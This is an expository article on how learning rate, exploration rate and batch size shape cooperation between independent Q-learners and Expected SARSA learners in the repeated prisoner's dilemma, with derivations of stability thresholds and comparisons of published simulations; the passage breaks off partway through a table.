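# How learning rate, exploration rate and batch size affect cooperation between independent reinforcement learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

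## What are the game, the learners and the settings?

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Both get a higher payoff from mutual cooperation than from mutual defection, but each gets a higher payoff by defecting, whatever the other does. In the repeated version, the same two players play multiple rounds and can react to earlier ones.

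In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, keeps a running estimate of how much reward each one brings, and comes to favour those with higher estimates. Two such programs are independent learners if each updates its estimates from its own rewards and treats the other as part of its environment. Neither is programmed to cooperate, yet in simulations some pairs end up cooperating nearly all the time, while others defect permanently. Much of the difference depends on a few numbers that the programmer sets in advance. The learning rate determines how much one experience changes an estimate, the exploration rate determines how often the program acts at random, and the batch size is the number of rounds it plays between updates.

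Such cooperation can be good or bad, depending on who is cooperating. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, note that two research communities have studied it almost independently and want opposite outcomes. Reinforcement learning researchers mostly want cooperation, since separately trained programs will have to get along, while economists mostly fear it because the programs may be setting prices for rival sellers. In that setting, cooperating means keeping prices high and defecting means undercutting the rival, so customers pay more when the programs cooperate. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, add that such collusion would most likely be legal under current antitrust law.

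### The game

When one player defects and the other cooperates, the defector receives the payoff T (temptation) and the cooperator receives S (the sucker's payoff). Two cooperators each receive R (reward), and two defectors each receive P (punishment). The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Most authors also require 2R > T + S, so that two players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating. The payoffs below are from one of the games that Barfuss and Meylahn (2023) simulated in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*.

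| Own action | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R = 1 | S = −0.2 |
| Defect | T = 1.5 | P = 0 |

If the game is played only once, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. Defecting earns 1.5 instead of 1 if the other player cooperates, and 0 instead of −0.2 if the other defects. Two players who reason this way both defect and get 0 each, when they could have had 1 each by cooperating.

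Repetition can make cooperation worthwhile because defecting now can reduce a player's later payoffs. Let δ, the discount factor, be the weight that a player gives to next round's payoff relative to this round's. Suppose the other player cooperates until either player defects, then defects forever. Cooperating throughout is then worth 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ), while defecting now earns 1.5 and nothing afterwards. The two are equal at δ = 1/3, and cooperating is worth more when δ is higher. For example, cooperating is worth 10 at δ = 0.9 but only 1.25 at δ = 0.2.

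This is a simple case of the folk theorem in game theory. If the players are patient enough, repetition can sustain cooperation as an equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Constant defection is also an equilibrium, because the best reply to an opponent who always defects is to always defect. The argument for cooperation also assumes that the players don't know which round is the last. If they do, they will defect in that round, which leaves them no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Experiments with people avoid this problem by ending the game at random, with probability 1 − δ after each round. *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) explains this design in a comparison of learning programs with human players.

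Payoff scales differ between papers, but they can be converted because adding a constant to all four payoffs, or multiplying them all by a positive number, changes no player's preferences. The learners' starting estimates have to be converted in the same way. Kasberger and colleagues use T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12, with R at 32, 40 or 48. Subtracting 25 and dividing by R − 25 puts these payoffs on the scale of the table above. The game with R = 48 then has T ≈ 1.09 and S ≈ −0.57, and the harsher game with R = 32 has T ≈ 3.57 and S ≈ −1.86. In the harsher game, the extra gain from defecting on a cooperator is about five times what it is in the table.

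### Eight numbers per learner

The learners in most of this literature remember exactly one round. A learner's state is therefore what the two players just did, written CC, CD, DC or DD with the learner's own action first. When one player is in CD, the other is in DC. The learner stores a Q-value for each action in each state, eight in total. Each Q-value estimates the discounted sum of rewards that will follow from taking that action in that state.

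Those eight numbers determine a strategy, because the learner normally takes the action with the higher value. The learner can prefer either action in each of the four states, so there are sixteen memory-one strategies and 256 ordered pairs of them.

*Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* (Usui and Ueda, 2021) gives formulas for the eight values when both players use the same strategy and neither explores. The values below are for two players who use win-stay, lose-shift, with the payoffs above and δ = 0.9.

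| State | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| CC | 10 | 9.6 |
| CD | 7.9 | 9 |
| DC | 7.9 | 9 |
| DD | 10 | 9.6 |

The larger number in each row gives the strategy, which is to cooperate if both players did the same thing last round and defect otherwise. Only three strategies can be stable when both players use the same one: this strategy, grim trigger and always defect. The margin in the top row is thin. A player who defects after CC collects 1.5 instead of 1, suffers one round of mutual defection, and then returns to mutual cooperation, which lowers the long-run payoff by only 0.4 out of 10.

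### How one round changes the table

Learners do not start with these values. They have to build them up from experience, and the standard way to do it is Q-learning. After each round the learner revises one entry, the one for the state it was in and the action it took:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + δ · max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the payoff just received, s′ is the new state, and max Q(s′, ·) is the higher of the two values stored for that state. The sum r + δ · max Q(s′, ·) is the target, a new estimate of the action's value. The learning rate α is the fraction of the gap between the old estimate and the target that one update closes.

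Suppose a learner has the values in the table above and both players have just cooperated, so the state is CC. The learner cooperates again, but the other player unexpectedly defects. The learner receives −0.2 and moves to CD, where the higher of its two values is 9. The target is −0.2 + 0.9 × 9 = 7.9, while the old estimate was 10. With α = 0.1, the new value of cooperating after CC is 10 − 0.1 × 2.1 = 9.79, which is still above the 9.6 for defecting, so the learner's strategy doesn't change. With α = 0.3, the new value is 10 − 0.3 × 2.1 = 9.37, which is below 9.6, so this single defection makes the learner switch from cooperating to defecting after mutual cooperation.

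Barfuss and Meylahn use a close relative of Q-learning called Expected SARSA (the letters stand for state, action, reward, state, action). The only difference lies in how it values the next state:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + δ · Σ x(a′|s′) Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The term x(a′|s′) is the probability that the learner would take action a′ in the new state, including by exploration. Expected SARSA uses these probabilities to average over the next actions, whereas Q-learning uses the best next value, as though the learner will make no more random moves. Suppose that in CD the learner defects with probability 0.95 and explores by cooperating with probability 0.05. The next state is then worth 0.95 × 9 + 0.05 × 7.9 = 8.945 instead of 9, and the target falls from 7.9 to about 7.85. This difference is small, and it vanishes as the exploration rate approaches zero. At high exploration rates it is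 large enough that an exact threshold computed for one rule may not hold for the other.

Meylahn and Schäfer use ordinary Q-learning but multiply every payoff by 1 − δ, which keeps all the values between S and T. This doesn't change how the learners behave if their starting values are multiplied by the same factor, but it shrinks the gaps between values. For example, the margin of 0.4 in the table becomes 0.04.

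Q-learning is proven to find the best strategy, under mild conditions, for a single learner in an environment that does not change. Schaefer (2022), in *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, points out that the proof no longer applies when two learners play each other, because each is a changing part of the other's environment. This is why so much of the evidence about pairs of learners comes from simulation.

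### The settings

A learner that always took the action with the higher estimated value might never discover that the other action was better. The usual remedy is ε-greedy choice, in which the learner takes the higher-valued action most of the time and occasionally picks at random. Authors define the exploration rate, ε, in two ways.

ε is usually defined as the probability of choosing an action uniformly at random. With two actions, half of those random choices fall on the preferred action, so the learner plays the less valued one with probability ε/2. Four of the works use this definition: Barfuss and Meylahn; Schaefer; Meylahn and Schäfer; and Kasberger and colleagues. Bertrand and colleagues instead define ε as the probability of playing the less valued action, so their values must be doubled for comparison. They report that cooperation disappears at ε = 0.2, which corresponds to ε =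 0.4 in the other four works.

At ε = 0.1, each player departs from its own strategy in 5% of rounds, and at least one of the two does so in nearly 10%. The figure for the pair is 1% at ε = 0.01 and 36% at the ε = 0.4 just mentioned. At 36%, a strategy that needs several consecutive rounds without a departure in order to work will rarely get them.

The learning rate α controls how long past experience influences an estimate. If the target stayed fixed, an estimate would need 69 updates to halve its error at α = 0.01, seven at α = 0.1 and two at α = 0.3. A learner updates the estimate for a state and action only when it takes that action in that state, so these updates may be much rarer than rounds.

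A learner with discount factor δ looks roughly 1/(1 − δ) rounds ahead, which is two and a half rounds at δ = 0.6, twenty at 0.95 and a hundred at 0.99. Researchers differ on whether δ belongs to the game or to the algorithm. Kasberger and colleagues treat it as part of the game, like the payoffs, and vary it as experimenters do in studies with people. Meylahn and Schäfer list it with α and ε among the settings of the algorithm. The mathematics is the same either way, but a designer can choose δ only if it is a setting of the algorithm.

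The main simulations cover quite different ranges, and the table gives ε in the usual definition throughout.

| Work | Update rule | α | ε | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schaefer | Q-learning | 0.01–0.1 | 0.01–0.1 | 0.525–0.975 |
| Barfuss and Meylahn | Expected SARSA | 0.1 online, 0.3 in batches | 0.01 online, 0.1 in batches | 0.98 online, 0.99 in batches |
| Bertrand and colleagues | Q-learning, one table for both players | 0.1 in most runs | twice the printed value | 0.6 |
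| Meylahn and Schäfer | Q-learning, payoffs times 1 − δ | 0.1–0.2 | 0.1–0.2 | 0.55–0.85 |
| Kasberger and colleagues | Q-learning | 0.05–0.25 | starts at 1 and decays towards 0 | 0.5–0.95 |

Bertrand and colleagues study self-play, in which both players act from a single shared table of Q-values, so their learners are not strictly independent. In the work of Kasberger and colleagues, exploration decays towards zero, so no single ε describes it. They instead report how many times, on average, a learner tries each entry of its Q-table through random exploration alone before exploration ends. This number is about 20 in their baseline and between 4 and 1,000 in the variants.

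The batch size, K, is the number of rounds a learner plays between updates. An online learner updates after every round, as in the worked example, so K = 1. A batch learner keeps its strategy fixed for K rounds, averages what it saw, and then updates its values. Barfuss and Meylahn give such a learner two tables. It acts from one, which stays fixed during the batch. In the other, it estimates values from the incoming rewards, giving every sample of a state and action equal weight. After the batch, it moves the acting table towards those estimates by the fraction α. Larger batches reduce sampling noise, the random error that comes from learning on finitely many rounds. An infinite batch would remove this noise, leaving the deterministic dynamics, in which the starting values determine everything that follows. Larger batches also mean fewer updates. With K = 4,096, a learner makes only 488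 updates in two million rounds.

### What counts as cooperation

Papers on this subject report cooperation as a percentage, but they differ in what the percentage measures. Schaefer runs each game for one million rounds, inspects the final Q-values, and reports the share of runs that end in a cooperative pair of strategies. Barfuss and Meylahn mainly do the same, but count only runs in which both players use win-stay, lose-shift. Meylahn and Schäfer's learners never stop exploring, so no pair of strategies is final. They measure occupation time, the fraction of all rounds that a run spends in a given pair. Kasberger and colleagues measure behaviour instead of strategies. They switch learning off once it has finished and count how often the players cooperate over the next 1,000 rounds.

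These measures can give very different results for the same runs. For example, both learners might always defect for the first 900,000 rounds of a million-round run and then switch to win-stay, lose-shift. If this happened in all ten runs of an experiment, every run would end in a cooperative pair, so the first measure would be 100%. Occupation time would be 10%, and the frequency of mutual cooperation, at ε = 0.1, would be about 8%.

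The other source of trouble is the label "cooperative". One can calculate how often two players will actually be in mutual cooperation when both hold to a given strategy:

| Strategy of both players | Cooperative by the definitions of Schaefer and of Meylahn and Schäfer? | Rounds of mutual cooperation, no exploration | The same at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Yes | 100% | 82% |
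| Cooperate only after mutual defection | Yes | 50% | 43% |
| Grim trigger | No | 100% if they start from it | 2.5% |
| Always defect | No | 0% | 0.25% |

Bertrand and colleagues call the strategy in the second row lose-shift, Meylahn and Schäfer call it anti-grim trigger, and Kasberger and colleagues call it win-shift, lose-shift. Two players who both follow it alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection as long as neither deviates. Schaefer counts such a pair as fully cooperative because the definition requires only that mutual defection not be permanent and that neither player cooperate against a defector more than half the time. A measure based on how often the players cooperate would rate the same pair as half cooperative.

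Both definitions exclude grim trigger, even though two grim-trigger players cooperate for ever if left undisturbed. As the last column shows, a single accidental defection sends the pair into mutual defection, which they leave only when both explore in the same round. At ε = 0.1 this happens once in 400 rounds on average. The exclusion seems right for learners that keep exploring, but it is less obviously right for learners whose exploration falls to zero, because a grim-trigger pair may then cooperate indefinitely.

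Meylahn and Schäfer tested a single formula for predicting which games favour cooperation, and its accuracy depended on how cooperation was defined. They scored it with macro F1, on which perfect prediction earns 1 and giving the same answer every time earns at most 0.5. The formula scored about 0.95 when "cooperation" meant that the players spent less than half of all rounds in mutual defection, but only 0.6 to 0.7 when it meant that they spent at least half of all rounds in mutual cooperation. Much of the difference came from rounds in which one player cooperated and the other defected, which were common in precisely the games where the formula predicted cooperation. They conclude that the formula marks the point where defection stops dominating, which is a weaker condition than mutual cooperation taking over.

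## How much exploration can cooperative strategies survive?

Two learners keep cooperating only if their learned values continue to favour it. Suppose both use the same strategy and have learned accurate values against each other. The strategy is stable if, in every state, the action it prescribes has the higher value. If the other action has the higher value in any state, learners that keep exploring will eventually learn this and change strategy.

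Exploration also interrupts cooperation itself through random defections, so a cooperative strategy must be able to restore it. When both players act partly at random, they punish defection and reward cooperation less reliably. Above some exploration rate, the future benefit of cooperating is too small to outweigh the immediate gain from defecting.

### Three strategies out of sixteen

For each of the sixteen memory-one strategies, Usui and Ueda assumed that both players use it, solved for the eight values, and checked algebraically whether those values lead back to the same strategy. Only always defect, grim trigger, and win-stay, lose-shift passed.

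A round's payoff and the next state depend only on the two actions in that round, so the current state matters to a learner only because it determines the other player's action. If the other player takes the same action in two states, the learner's values are the same in both, and so is its best action.

This rules out the eight strategies that prescribe different actions after CD and DC. When one player is in CD, the other is in DC, so two players using such a strategy would take opposite actions. Both actions can be best replies only if the best reply to cooperation is defection and the best reply to defection is cooperation. But after CC both players are in the same state and take the same action, so they answer cooperation with cooperation or defection with defection, and neither can then be a best reply.

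Four more strategies cooperate after both CD and DC. If a learner defects while such a player cooperates, the player cooperates again in the next round. The learner can therefore defect forever and collect T every round, so cooperating is never the best reply.

The last four strategies defect after both CD and DC, and differ only in what they do after CC and DD. One of them cooperates only after mutual defection. A player using it would do better to defect when it is about to cooperate, because it would get T instead of R and mutual defection would follow in the next round either way. The other three are the ones on Usui and Ueda's list.

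Always defect is stable whatever the discount factor δ and exploration rate ε, because nothing a learner does changes how the other player will behave. The other two are stable only under certain conditions on δ and ε. Usui and Ueda considered only pairs in which both players use the same strategy, but Barfuss and Meylahn analysed all 256 pairs and found the same three equilibria.

### Why tit-for-tat fails

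Tit-for-tat, the best-known cooperative strategy, is missing from the list. It repeats the other player's last move, so it cooperates after CC and DC and defects after CD and DD. This makes it one of the eight strategies that treat CD and DC differently.

If a learner cooperated last round, a tit-for-tat opponent will cooperate now, whether the last state was CC or CD. The learner's values are therefore the same in both states, but to play tit-for-tat itself, it would have to cooperate after CC and defect after CD. Usui and Ueda found an exception only where T + S = R + P and δ is exactly (T − R)/(R − S), which makes the two actions equally good.

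The strategy a learner switches to depends on its patience. In the game with T = 1.5 and S = −0.2, unconditional cooperation is the best reply to tit-for-tat when δ is above about 0.42, according to Usui and Ueda's formulas. If both players learn to cooperate unconditionally, the best reply for each is then to always defect. Two tit-for-tat players can therefore end up defecting permanently, even though each change of strategy was an improvement for the learner that made it.

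Bertrand and colleagues point out that the three stable strategies are all subgame perfect equilibria, which means that following the strategy is a best reply after every history, including those that contain mistakes. Tit-for-tat is not a subgame perfect equilibrium. Its weakness shows only after someone has deviated, which happens routinely when learners explore.

### One accidental defection

Suppose two players have been cooperating and the first defects while exploring. The table shows the next rounds if nobody explores again, with the first player's action written first.

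| Round | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger | Win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the accident) | DC | DC | DC |
| 2 | CD | DD | DD |
| 3 | DC | DD | CC |
| 4 | CD | DD | CC |

Two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting. With the payoffs above, each averages 0.65 a round instead of 1. Two grim-trigger players defect from round 2 onwards. Two win-stay, lose-shift players both defect once, which puts them in the same state again, and then both cooperate.

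Under win-stay, lose-shift, the round of mutual defection punishes the player who defected and prompts both players to start cooperating again. If one player explores by cooperating during that round, the two actions differ again and both players defect once more in the next round, which delays the return to cooperation but does not prevent it.

Two grim-trigger players leave mutual cooperation with a probability of about ε per round, but return to it with a probability of only ε²/4, because both must explore at once. In the long run they cooperate with each other in a fraction ε/4 of rounds, so less exploration leads to less cooperation. At ε = 0.01, a spell of mutual cooperation lasts 100 rounds on average, and the next one starts 40,000 rounds later. This is why Barfuss and Meylahn call win-stay, lose-shift the only robustly cooperative equilibrium.

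### How patient must the learners be?

Without exploration, the condition for win-stay, lose-shift takes one line. A player that defects after mutual cooperation gets T now and P in the next round, after which cooperation resumes. A player that keeps cooperating gets R in both rounds. Cooperating is better if R + δR > T + δP, or

δ > (T − R)/(R − P).

No other state adds a condition. After DD the other player is about to cooperate, just as after CC, so the comparison between cooperating and defecting is the same. After CD or DC the other player is about to defect, and defecting too gives a higher immediate payoff and restores cooperation sooner than cooperating would.

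For grim trigger, the punishment never ends. The earlier comparison between cooperating for ever and defecting now gives, for any payoffs,

δ > (T − R)/(T − P).

Grim trigger always has a lower threshold than win-stay, lose-shift, because its longer punishment also deters less patient players. With T = 1.5, R = 1 and P = 0, grim trigger needs δ above 1/3 and win-stay, lose-shift needs δ above 1/2. With T = 1.25, the thresholds are 0.2 and 0.25.

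Some payoffs rule out the robust cooperation that win-stay, lose-shift provides, even when grim trigger can still sustain cooperation. If T + P is at least 2R, a defector loses no more from one round of mutual defection than it gained by defecting, so win-stay, lose-shift is not stable at any discount factor below 1. This is true of the harshest game of Kasberger and colleagues (T = 50, R = 32, P = 25), where win-stay, lose-shift would need a discount factor of at least 18/7, or about 2.6, while grim trigger needs only 0.72.

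Usui and Ueda tested both thresholds with a Q-learner (α = 0.2, ε = 0.01) facing an opponent with a fixed strategy. Their payoffs were T = 6, R = 4, P = 1 and S = 0, which put the thresholds for δ at 2/3 for win-stay, lose-shift and 2/5 for grim trigger. Against win-stay, lose-shift, the learner adopted the same strategy at δ = 0.9 and learned to always defect at δ = 0.2, as predicted. Against grim trigger, it adopted grim trigger at both values of δ, although it was predicted to defect at δ = 0.2.

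The learner failed because it had too little experience. A grim-trigger opponent that never errs will defect forever after one defection, so the learner gets only one chance per run to defect after mutual cooperation. At δ = 0.2 that action has a value of 6.25, but all estimates started at zero, and a single update with α = 0.2 raises the estimate only to about 1.2. Usui and Ueda then made the opponent take the wrong action 1% of the time. This allowed mutual cooperation to recur, so the learner could try defecting repeatedly, and it learned to always defect at δ = 0.2. The thresholds apply to learners with accurate value estimates, which a learner may never reach without some randomness.

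### What exploration does to the threshold

Barfuss and Meylahn derived the conditions for learners that explore at a constant rate. For win-stay, lose-shift under their update rule, Expected SARSA, the derivation is short because the only feature of the state that matters is whether the players' last actions matched. The players are "in step" after CC or DD and "out of step" after CD or DC.

Players who are in step both intend to cooperate, and players who are out of step both intend to defect. In either case they will be in step after the next round if both carry out their intention or if both explore away from it. The chance of this is the same from both starting points, so the advantage of being in step lasts for one round only. Rounds in which exactly one player departs from its intention contribute equally to both cases and cancel. What remains is

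value of being in step − value of being out of step = (1 − ε)(R − P).

Now take a learner that is in step and compare its two actions. The other player cooperates with probability 1 − ε/2, so the immediate gain from defecting is

(1 − ε/2)(T − R) + (ε/2)(P − S).

Cooperating keeps the players in step with probability 1 − ε/2, while defecting does so with probability ε/2, when the other player happens to defect as well. Cooperating therefore raises the chance of being in step next round by 1 − ε. It is the better action if

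δ(1 − ε)²(R − P) > (1 − ε/2)(T − R) + (ε/2)(P − S).

With R = 1 and P = 0, this is Barfuss and Meylahn's formula:

δ > [2(T − 1) + ε(1 − S − T)] / [2(1 − ε)²].

Exploration raises the threshold mainly through the squared factor, (1 − ε)². One 1 − ε is there because a defection no longer reliably puts the players out of step, and the other because being out of step is no longer reliably bad. With T = 1.5, S = −0.2 and ε = 0.1, the immediate gain from defecting is 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.485, slightly less than the 0.5 it would be without exploration. But the next-round loss that deters defection falls from 1 to 0.81 before discounting, so the threshold is 0.485/0.81, or about 0.60.

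The threshold is 0.73 at ε = 0.2 and 0.93 at ε = 0.3. Above ε ≈ 0.33, the threshold exceeds 1, so even the most patient learners cannot sustain the strategy.

Cooperation can survive more exploration in the game with T = 1.25 and S = −0.25. Defecting gains 0.25 whatever the other player does, so exploration doesn't change the temptation and the formula reduces to δ > 0.25/(1 − ε)². The threshold for δ rises from 0.25 without exploration to 0.31 at ε = 0.1, 0.39 at 0.2 and 0.51 at 0.3, and reaches 1 only at ε = 0.5. Halving the temptation raises the highest tolerable exploration rate by about half.

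### The update rule changes the answer

These numbers hold for Expected SARSA, which includes the effect of the learner's own future exploration in its value estimates. Q-learning leaves this effect out, although the other player's exploration still affects the learner's rewards.

Bertrand and colleagues proved that win-stay, lose-shift can be stable under Q-learning if δ exceeds (T − R)/(R − P) and ε is "small enough". How small follows from the Bellman equations, which set each value equal to the expected payoff plus the discounted value of the next state. The threshold below is a calculation from those equations, and it agrees with the value differences in Bertrand and colleagues' appendix once their ε is doubled. For R = 1 and P = 0,

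δ > [2(T − 1) + ε(1 − S − T)] / {(1 − ε)[2 − ε(1 + T − S)]}.

Only the denominator has changed. The next table compares the thresholds in both games.

| ε | T = 1.5, S = −0.2: Expected SARSA | T = 1.5, S = −0.2: Q-learning | T = 1.25, S = −0.25: Expected SARSA | T = 1.25, S = −0.25: Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| 0.2 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
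| 0.3 | 0.93 | never stable | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| 0.4 | never stable | never stable | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Highest ε at which any δ suffices | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.44 |

Q-learning is stricter than Expected SARSA because it counts the other player's accidents but not the learner's own. A learner that is out of step intends to defect, so it earns T when the other player cooperates by accident. A learner that is in step intends to cooperate, so it gets S when the other player defects by accident. These accidents raise the value of being out of step and lower the value of being in step. In Expected SARSA, the learner's own accidents offset this effect. The advantage of being in step is (1 − ε)(R − P) under Expected SARSA but only (1 − ε/2)(R − P) − (ε/2)(T − S) under Q-learning, which is always smaller because T − S is larger than R − P in every prisoner's dilemma.

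At ε = 0.3 in the game with T = 1.5, the advantage is 0.595 under Q-learning and 0.7 under Expected SARSA. Multiplying it by 1 − ε gives the deterrent before discounting, which is about 0.42 for Q-learning and 0.49 for Expected SARSA. The immediate gain from defecting is 0.455 under both rules. An Expected SARSA learner with a high enough discount factor will therefore keep cooperating, while a Q-learner with the same settings will not.

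At ε = 0.1 the difference between the two rules hardly matters, since the thresholds are 0.60 and 0.62. At ε = 0.2 or more, a threshold published for one rule is a poor estimate of the other's.

### Grim trigger can be too harsh for patient learners

One would expect grim trigger, with its lower threshold, to tolerate more exploration at every discount factor. It doesn't. Barfuss and Meylahn found that δ must lie between two bounds. With R = 1 and P = 0, the lower bound is

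[2(T − 1) + ε(1 − S − T)] / {(1 − ε)[2T − ε(S + T)]}

and the upper bound, with the signs arranged so that both parts are positive, is

[−2S − ε(1 − S − T)] / {(1 − ε)[εT − (2 − ε)S]}.

The lower bound keeps the learner from defecting after mutual cooperation, and it is always below the threshold for win-stay, lose-shift. The upper bound is needed because grim trigger requires the learner to keep defecting in the other states.

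Grim trigger is not stable when T = 1.5, S = −0.2, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.99. When both players are stuck in mutual defection, a learner that cooperates anyway gives up 0.2 if the other player defects and 0.5 if the other player cooperates, or 0.215 on average. But there is a 5% chance that the other player will cooperate through exploration, which would restore mutual cooperation. At this δ, returning to mutual cooperation is worth about 8.3 more than staying in mutual defection, so the discounted 5% chance is worth about 0.41, and cooperating is the better action. At δ = 0.9, the same chance is worth only 0.213, slightly less than the 0.215 the learner gives up.

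The best reply to grim trigger is then to cooperate unconditionally, and the best reply to unconditional cooperation is to always defect. Patience normally helps cooperation, but here it undermines a cooperative equilibrium.

| ε | Stable range of δ, T = 1.5, S = −0.2 | Stable range of δ, T = 1.25, S = −0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.34 to 0.986 | 0.20 to 0.990 |
| 0.1 | 0.38 to 0.90 | 0.23 to 0.93 |
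| 0.2 | 0.43 to 0.87 | 0.27 to 0.89 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 to 0.89 | 0.32 to 0.89 |
| 0.4 | 0.59 to 0.94 | 0.40 to 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 to 1 | 0.50 to 1 |

For very patient learners, grim trigger is thus stable at tiny exploration rates, unstable at intermediate ones, and stable again at high ones. When exploration is very rare, the other player almost never cooperates by accident, so a player loses more by waiting for it than it gains. When exploration is frequent, such accidents are common, but the restored cooperation soon breaks down again. Grim trigger produces little cooperation at high exploration rates, even though it is stable there. At ε = 0.5, both players in a grim-trigger pair cooperate in one round out of eight, less often than two players who choose at random.

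Barfuss and Meylahn tested the upper bound on the discount factor with deterministic learning dynamics at δ = 0.99. At ε = 0.01, some starting values led to grim trigger in the game with T = 1.25, but none did in the game with T = 1.5. The formula puts the bound at 0.990 for the first game and 0.986 for the second. The result is strong evidence for the formula because δ lies between two such close bounds.

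Q-learning also lowers the upper bound, from 0.90 to 0.87 at ε = 0.1 in the game with T = 1.5. This comes from the same calculation with the Bellman equations. A Q-learner ignores its own future exploration, so its values are computed as if restored cooperation lasted about twice as long as it will.

*Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (2026) reports similar shifts among simpler learners. Each player distinguishes only two states and so has four strategies, which gives sixteen possible strategy pairs. With the payoffs held fixed, the pattern of best replies changes at particular combinations of discount factor and exploration rate.

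### Stable strategies that learners rarely reach

The thresholds show where cooperation can last. When δ is too low for win-stay, lose-shift to be stable, learners may still play it for a while, but they will move away from it once their value estimates are accurate. Some cooperation can occur even without a stable strategy. Meylahn and Schäfer found that pairs of Q-learners spent noticeable time either always cooperating or cooperating only after mutual defection, mostly when R was close to T. Neither strategy is stable in a prisoner's dilemma, and learners keep drifting in and out of them.

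Even when δ is high enough for a cooperative strategy to be stable, learners may not reach one, because always defect is stable at the same settings. Which strategy they reach depends on where they start, how they update, and how easily noise moves them off a strategy. Grim trigger was practically absent from Meylahn and Schäfer's simulations, even in the many games where it is an equilibrium. Win-stay, lose-shift can be scarce too. Barfuss and Meylahn's batch learners cooperated little at ε = 0.3, although their discount factor of 0.99 was above the threshold at that exploration rate in both games (0.93 in one and 0.51 in the other).

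## How does the learning rate affect the chance of cooperation?

The learning rate α does not appear in the stability conditions, because the size of a learner's steps does not change the accurate values it approaches. But when several equilibria exist, α can change which one two learners reach. An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the share of starting points from which learning ends in that equilibrium.

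Ordinary simulations are a poor way to measure how α changes these basins, because the learners update on single, partly random rounds and α also determines how far each chance outcome moves their values. Researchers isolate the effect on the basins by replacing sampled rewards with exact averages.

### Jumping straight to the best reply

With α = 1 and perfect information, each player switches at every update to its best reply to the other's current strategy. Barfuss and Meylahn represent this as a network whose nodes are the 256 ordered pairs of strategies, with an arrow from each pair to the pair that results when both players switch. They searched all payoffs, discount factors and exploration rates and found that the basin of win-stay, lose-shift contains at most 4 of the 256 pairs, a share of 0.015625.

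Working out the best replies shows which four pairs these are. Where win-stay, lose-shift is stable, it is the best reply both to itself and to its opposite, the strategy that defects after CC and DD and cooperates after CD and DC. A learner facing the opposite strategy should defect when the other player is about to cooperate, because the other player will then cooperate again. When the other player is about to defect, the learner should cooperate, which lowers its payoff a little once but makes the other player cooperate from then on. These replies are win-stay, lose-shift. It is not the best reply to any other strategy, so both players must start with one of these two, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 pairs.

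The middle column of the table shows where all 256 pairs end up when T = 1.5, R = 1, P = 0, S = −0.2 and δ = 0.9, with very little exploration.

| Outcome | Both players jump at every update | Each player sometimes waits |
|---|---|---|
| Both play win-stay, lose-shift | 4 pairs (1.6%) | 12.5% |
| Both play grim trigger | 1 pair (0.4%) | 6.25% |
| Both always defect | 169 pairs (66%) | 81.25% |
| They swap strategies for ever | 82 pairs (32%) | 0% |

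The swapping occurs because both players update their strategies at the same time. Suppose one player always defects and the other uses win-stay, lose-shift. Each strategy is the best reply to itself, so the defector switches to win-stay, lose-shift while the other player switches to always defecting. The next update swaps them back.

In Decentralized Q-learning, players keep their strategies fixed for a long batch of rounds and then switch to a best reply, but each sometimes keeps its old strategy instead. Eventually one player switches while the other does not, which stops them from repeatedly switching at the same time. Meylahn analysed these learners in *Quantifying the likelihood of learning collusive strategy equilibria* (2025). The aim was to measure how likely collusion is for an algorithm that provably settles down, because according to *Can Decentralized Q-learning learn to collude?*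 (2024), none of the algorithms shown to collude had that guarantee.

The guarantee requires that players who switch to best replies one at a time can reach an equilibrium from any starting pair of strategies. Meylahn (2024) announced a proof that the prisoner's dilemma with one round of memory has this property. The chance of reaching a given equilibrium is then the fraction of individual strategies whose chain of best replies leads to it, a result that *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* restates. For win-stay, lose-shift, this is 2 out of 16, or 12.5% (last column of the table). That is eight times the 1.6% for simultaneous jumps, so the lower figure depends heavily on the assumption that both players always switch at the same time.

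### Moving part of the way

*Dynamical systems as a level of cognitive analysis of multi-agent learning* (Barfuss, 2021) describes two usual ways to remove the noise from learning. One is to let the learning rate α shrink to zero, so that the noise averages out over many tiny updates. The other is to use an infinite batch. Barfuss and Meylahn use the infinite batch, which is the only one of the two that leaves α free to vary.

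In their deterministic dynamics, a learner updates all eight of its values at once. The target for each action is its expected payoff plus the discounted value of what follows if both players keep their present strategies for ever. What matters for behaviour is the gap in each state, meaning the value of cooperating minus the value of defecting. A learner cooperates where its gap is positive. Each update moves the gap towards the gap between the two targets:

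gap ← (1 − α) × gap + α × target gap

With α = 1, every gap reaches its target immediately, so the learner can change its action in several states at once. With a small α, the gaps cross zero at different times, so the learner passes through intermediate strategies, and each one changes both players' targets.

The table below shows a path calculated from these equations without exploration, using the payoffs above, δ = 0.9 and α = 0.1. It starts from the pair that swapped strategies forever, with player 1 always defecting and player 2 using win-stay, lose-shift. The table omits both players' gaps after CD and DC because they stay negative.

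| Updates | Player 1's gap after CC | Player 1's gap after DD | Player 2's gap after CC | Player 2's gap after DD | Strategies (player 1, player 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.10 | −0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 | Always defect, win-stay lose-shift |
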